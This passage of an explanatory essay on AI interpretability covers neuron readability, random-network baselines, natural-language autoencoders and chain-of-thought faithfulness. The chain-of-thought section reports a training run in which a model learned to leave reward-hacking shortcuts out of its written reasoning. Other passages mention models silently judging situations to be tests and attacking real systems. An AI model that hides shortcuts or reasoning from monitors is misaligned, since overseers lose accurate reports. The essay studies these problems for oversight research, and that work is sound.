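Even the word "feature" is ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that it sometimes refers to a component of the network and sometimes to the thing in the world that the component represents. An engineer who reports a "debt feature" may mean a pattern of activations or the debt in the applicant's file, so the report could be about where the model represents a fact or which fact it represents.

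Researchers are again asking whether they need sparse autoencoders. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons in modern models are readable as they are. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90% of the units counted had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and thinks many neurons whose jobs seem unrelated began with one job and developed the others from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

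Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counts these as one topic will find more interpretable neurons than someone who doesn't, so the measurement involves a judgment about what a reader would find coherent.

The best unit may also depend on the task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text in open-weight models. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

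### Explaining an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, and about one test in twenty gives a "significant" result by chance.

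*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 film reviews. Several patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this better than chance.

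A standard statistical correction would remove the correlations, as it would have for the salmon. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because the probe does recover information. A random network scrambles the words of a review but preserves some of the information in them. The result shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, if a probe finds an applicant's postcode in the activations of the bank's model, that does not show that the model uses the postcode.

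The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomized copies of the network and report how much better the explanation fits the trained network. This takes little computation, because 20 random copies are enough to bring the smallest possible p-value to 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. For probes, the comparison removed some false discoveries and made many effects look much smaller.

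Several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, and random copies can't solve this deeper problem. Suppose one pathway in the bank's model responds to the amount of debt, another responds to the words "heavily indebted" in an employee's notes, and either is enough for a refusal. Switching off one pathway changes nothing because the other still causes the refusal, so an engineer might conclude that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites experiments on small networks in which researchers kept only the circuits that were faithful and as small as possible, and many incompatible ones still remained.

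The paper proposes that researchers state three things before they look for an explanation: the questions it should answer about the network, the form it may take, and how they will measure errors. The best explanation is then the one with the smallest average error:

average error = average over all the questions of the difference between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

An engineer might ask what happens when someone switches off part of the network, while an auditor might ask what happens when an applicant's age changes. These questions lead to different explanations, and the paper says none is "correct" for every purpose. But once someone has fixed the questions, the form of the explanation and the measure of error, how well an explanation does is a matter of fact. If several do equally well, researchers should report all of them.

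As in Merry and colleagues' definition, people choose the purpose, but they don't decide whether the answer is accurate. The statistical version accounts less for the reader. It can limit explanations to a size people can follow, but the paper's framework excludes studies of what people actually understand.

### The true algorithm or a useful account?

Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability have wanted to find the algorithm a network really uses. Bereska and Gavves, for example, wrote of searching for "the true, disentangled features". On this view, an explanation succeeds if it divides the network along the network's own structure, regardless of who reads it or why.

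Williams and colleagues doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists can describe a nerve cell's firing as a single event, or explain it through channels that open and close in the cell's membrane. Both descriptions identify mechanisms, and neither is more real. The choice depends on what the researcher wants to do. Sparse autoencoders present a similar choice, because some settings produce a few broad features and others produce many narrow ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that a broad "debt" feature and separate features for mortgages and credit cards could both be right and serve different purposes. A researcher looking for the true features will instead see this variation as a fault in the method.

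Their argument shows that several true descriptions can coexist, but not that every useful description is true. For example, the claim that the bank's model reads the debt figure contradicts the claim that it reads only the employee's notes. At least one of these claims is wrong, so they aren't descriptions of the same mechanism at two levels.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now judges its work more by its usefulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems on the way to safe advanced AI, and would measure progress with experiments. For example, a team that wants to detect harmful requests can compare an interpretability tool with any other method and use whichever detects more.

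In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real one. A tool may pass the test by relying on something that is absent elsewhere. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the kind of text changed. To predict such failures, researchers need to know which causal claims their evidence supports. The paper sorts evidence into three levels and illustrates them with a language model that declines harmful requests.

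| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in one layer predict whether the model will decline | Someone can read the coming refusal from this layer | This layer produces the refusal |
| Altering those activations changes how often the model declines | Altering this layer affects refusals on the requests tested | This is the only mechanism, or it works on new requests |
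| For one harmful request that the model answered, a particular alteration would have made it decline | A claim about that one request | The same claim about other requests |

Joshi and colleagues then examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. In a typical case, a paper described an experiment of the second kind as finding "the" circuit for a behaviour. This was a pilot study, and they inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not call the findings unreliable. A reader from outside the field could still take such a claim literally.

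They also criticize the four symmetries that Barbiero and colleagues proposed as a definition of interpretability. Researchers who look only for structure that people can already reason about may miss structure that affects the model's behaviour but matches no human concept. Making an account easier to understand can therefore make it less complete, even when the reader is an expert with plenty of time.

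Researchers who seek a model's true algorithm and those who want a useful tool need much of the same evidence. The first group has to rule out other algorithms that fit equally well, and the second has to show that its tool would not score as well on a random network. The two goals differ most when conditions change. A monitor that catches harmful requests now is useful even if nobody knows why it works, but not knowing why makes it harder for its builders to predict when it will stop working.

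### From mechanisms to plain words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also changed its interpretability priorities. Its interpretability team used to focus on trying to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

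Urgency was another reason, because the team increasingly has to investigate unwanted behaviour, including attacks by AI models on real computer systems. These investigations often depend on finding out what led the model to act, which its output may not reveal. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

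Lindsey reports more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems based on tools of this kind, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It consists of two copies of the language model under study:

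1. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of them in ordinary language.
2. The other copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

This method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it produces a paragraph of text that any reader can follow instead of a list of features. In both, the reconstruction error indicates how much the description leaves out.

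Faithfulness is less certain. Training rewards the two copies for rebuilding activations accurately, not for producing text that is true or readable, so in principle they could use words in a sense that human readers don't share. If the first copy always wrote "garden" for activations about debt, the second could learn to rebuild them perfectly while every human reader misunderstood the text. Barbiero and colleagues' definition has the same weakness because it relies on a sound translation between the model's variables and the user's words.

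Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so, and independent methods supported this. In another trial, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and agents with the translation tool did better than agents with the alternatives. These results show that the descriptions contain useful information, but an investigator still can't assume that any particular sentence in them is true.

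### Reasoning on the page

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Unlike an ordinary post-hoc explanation, this text is part of the model's input when it writes the answer. If the bank's model writes that the applicant owes $20,000, that sentence can influence the decision. An engineer could test whether it did by changing the figure in the reasoning to $2,000, leaving the applicant's file unchanged, and checking whether the model still rejects the application.

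But the model also processes the file internally, so a consideration can affect the decision without appearing in the written steps. Those steps may then faithfully describe only some of what influenced the decision.

An accident at Google showed how training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways around doing a task as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which looked like a great improvement. But the model also became less likely to mention the shortcuts it took. Someone who relied on its written reasoning would have missed 11.2% of them before the change and 36.4% after it.

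The penalty had partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning instead of avoiding them. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Lipton had warned in general terms that developers who tune explanations to please people may end up with misleading ones, but here nobody intended to tune the explanation. This one accidental run shows that written reasoning can become less complete while appearing to improve, though it can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

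The reader's purpose determines how much it matters whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. If a model writes out a mathematical proof, a mathematician can check every line without knowing how the model found it. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model considered an applicant's nationality can't rule it out by reading the explanation, because the model may have used nationality without mentioning it.

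### Asking the model why

When the loan officer asks why the bank's model refused an application, the model writes its reply as it writes any other text, by predicting what comes next. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call such replies self-explanations and describe them as highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They argue that language models have no access to the process that produced their earlier output. That may be too strong, since a model can reuse some of its internal results from the earlier text, but nothing ensures that the reply reports them accurately. Models also tend to agree with the person asking, and asking for a reason together with the decision may change the decision.

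Faithfulness is also hard to test here, because deletion tests assume that the output would otherwise stay the same. A language model may give different outputs for identical inputs, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite models that still classified the sentiment of a text after researchers had removed every word that expressed sentiment. If a model's explanation had cited one of those words, the unchanged output could mean that the explanation was false, or that the word was one of several clues that were each sufficient.

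Plausibility seems easier to measure because researchers can ask people whether they find an explanation convincing, but Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the answer depends on who is asked. A lay reader may be impressed by a diagnosis explained in technical terms, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is wrong. Averaging the two groups' ratings would hide this difference. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to consider raters' expertise when collecting and assessing these judgments. They also oppose scoring an explanation by its similarity to a single human one, because people may have different valid reasons for the same decision, such as labeling a comment as hate speech.

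Herrewijnen and colleagues mainly propose also judging self-explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. A doctor could treat the model's reply as an argument for a diagnosis and check it against the patient's test results. The argument may be sound and useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with this use. Requiring faithfulness makes more sense when someone needs to know about the model itself. A refused applicant in the EU is entitled to learn the procedure "actually applied", and a persuasive argument for refusing people with large debts would not describe that procedure.

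A language model can still help with such a letter if it doesn't have to supply the reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using language models to reword technical explanations to suit the reader, then checking the result, because it may omit or invent causes. The bank could keep its linear model for the decision, calculate the five contributions as before, and have a language model write the letter. A short program could then confirm that every figure in the letter matches the table, but a person would still have to check that the text doesn't add a reason the linear model never used.
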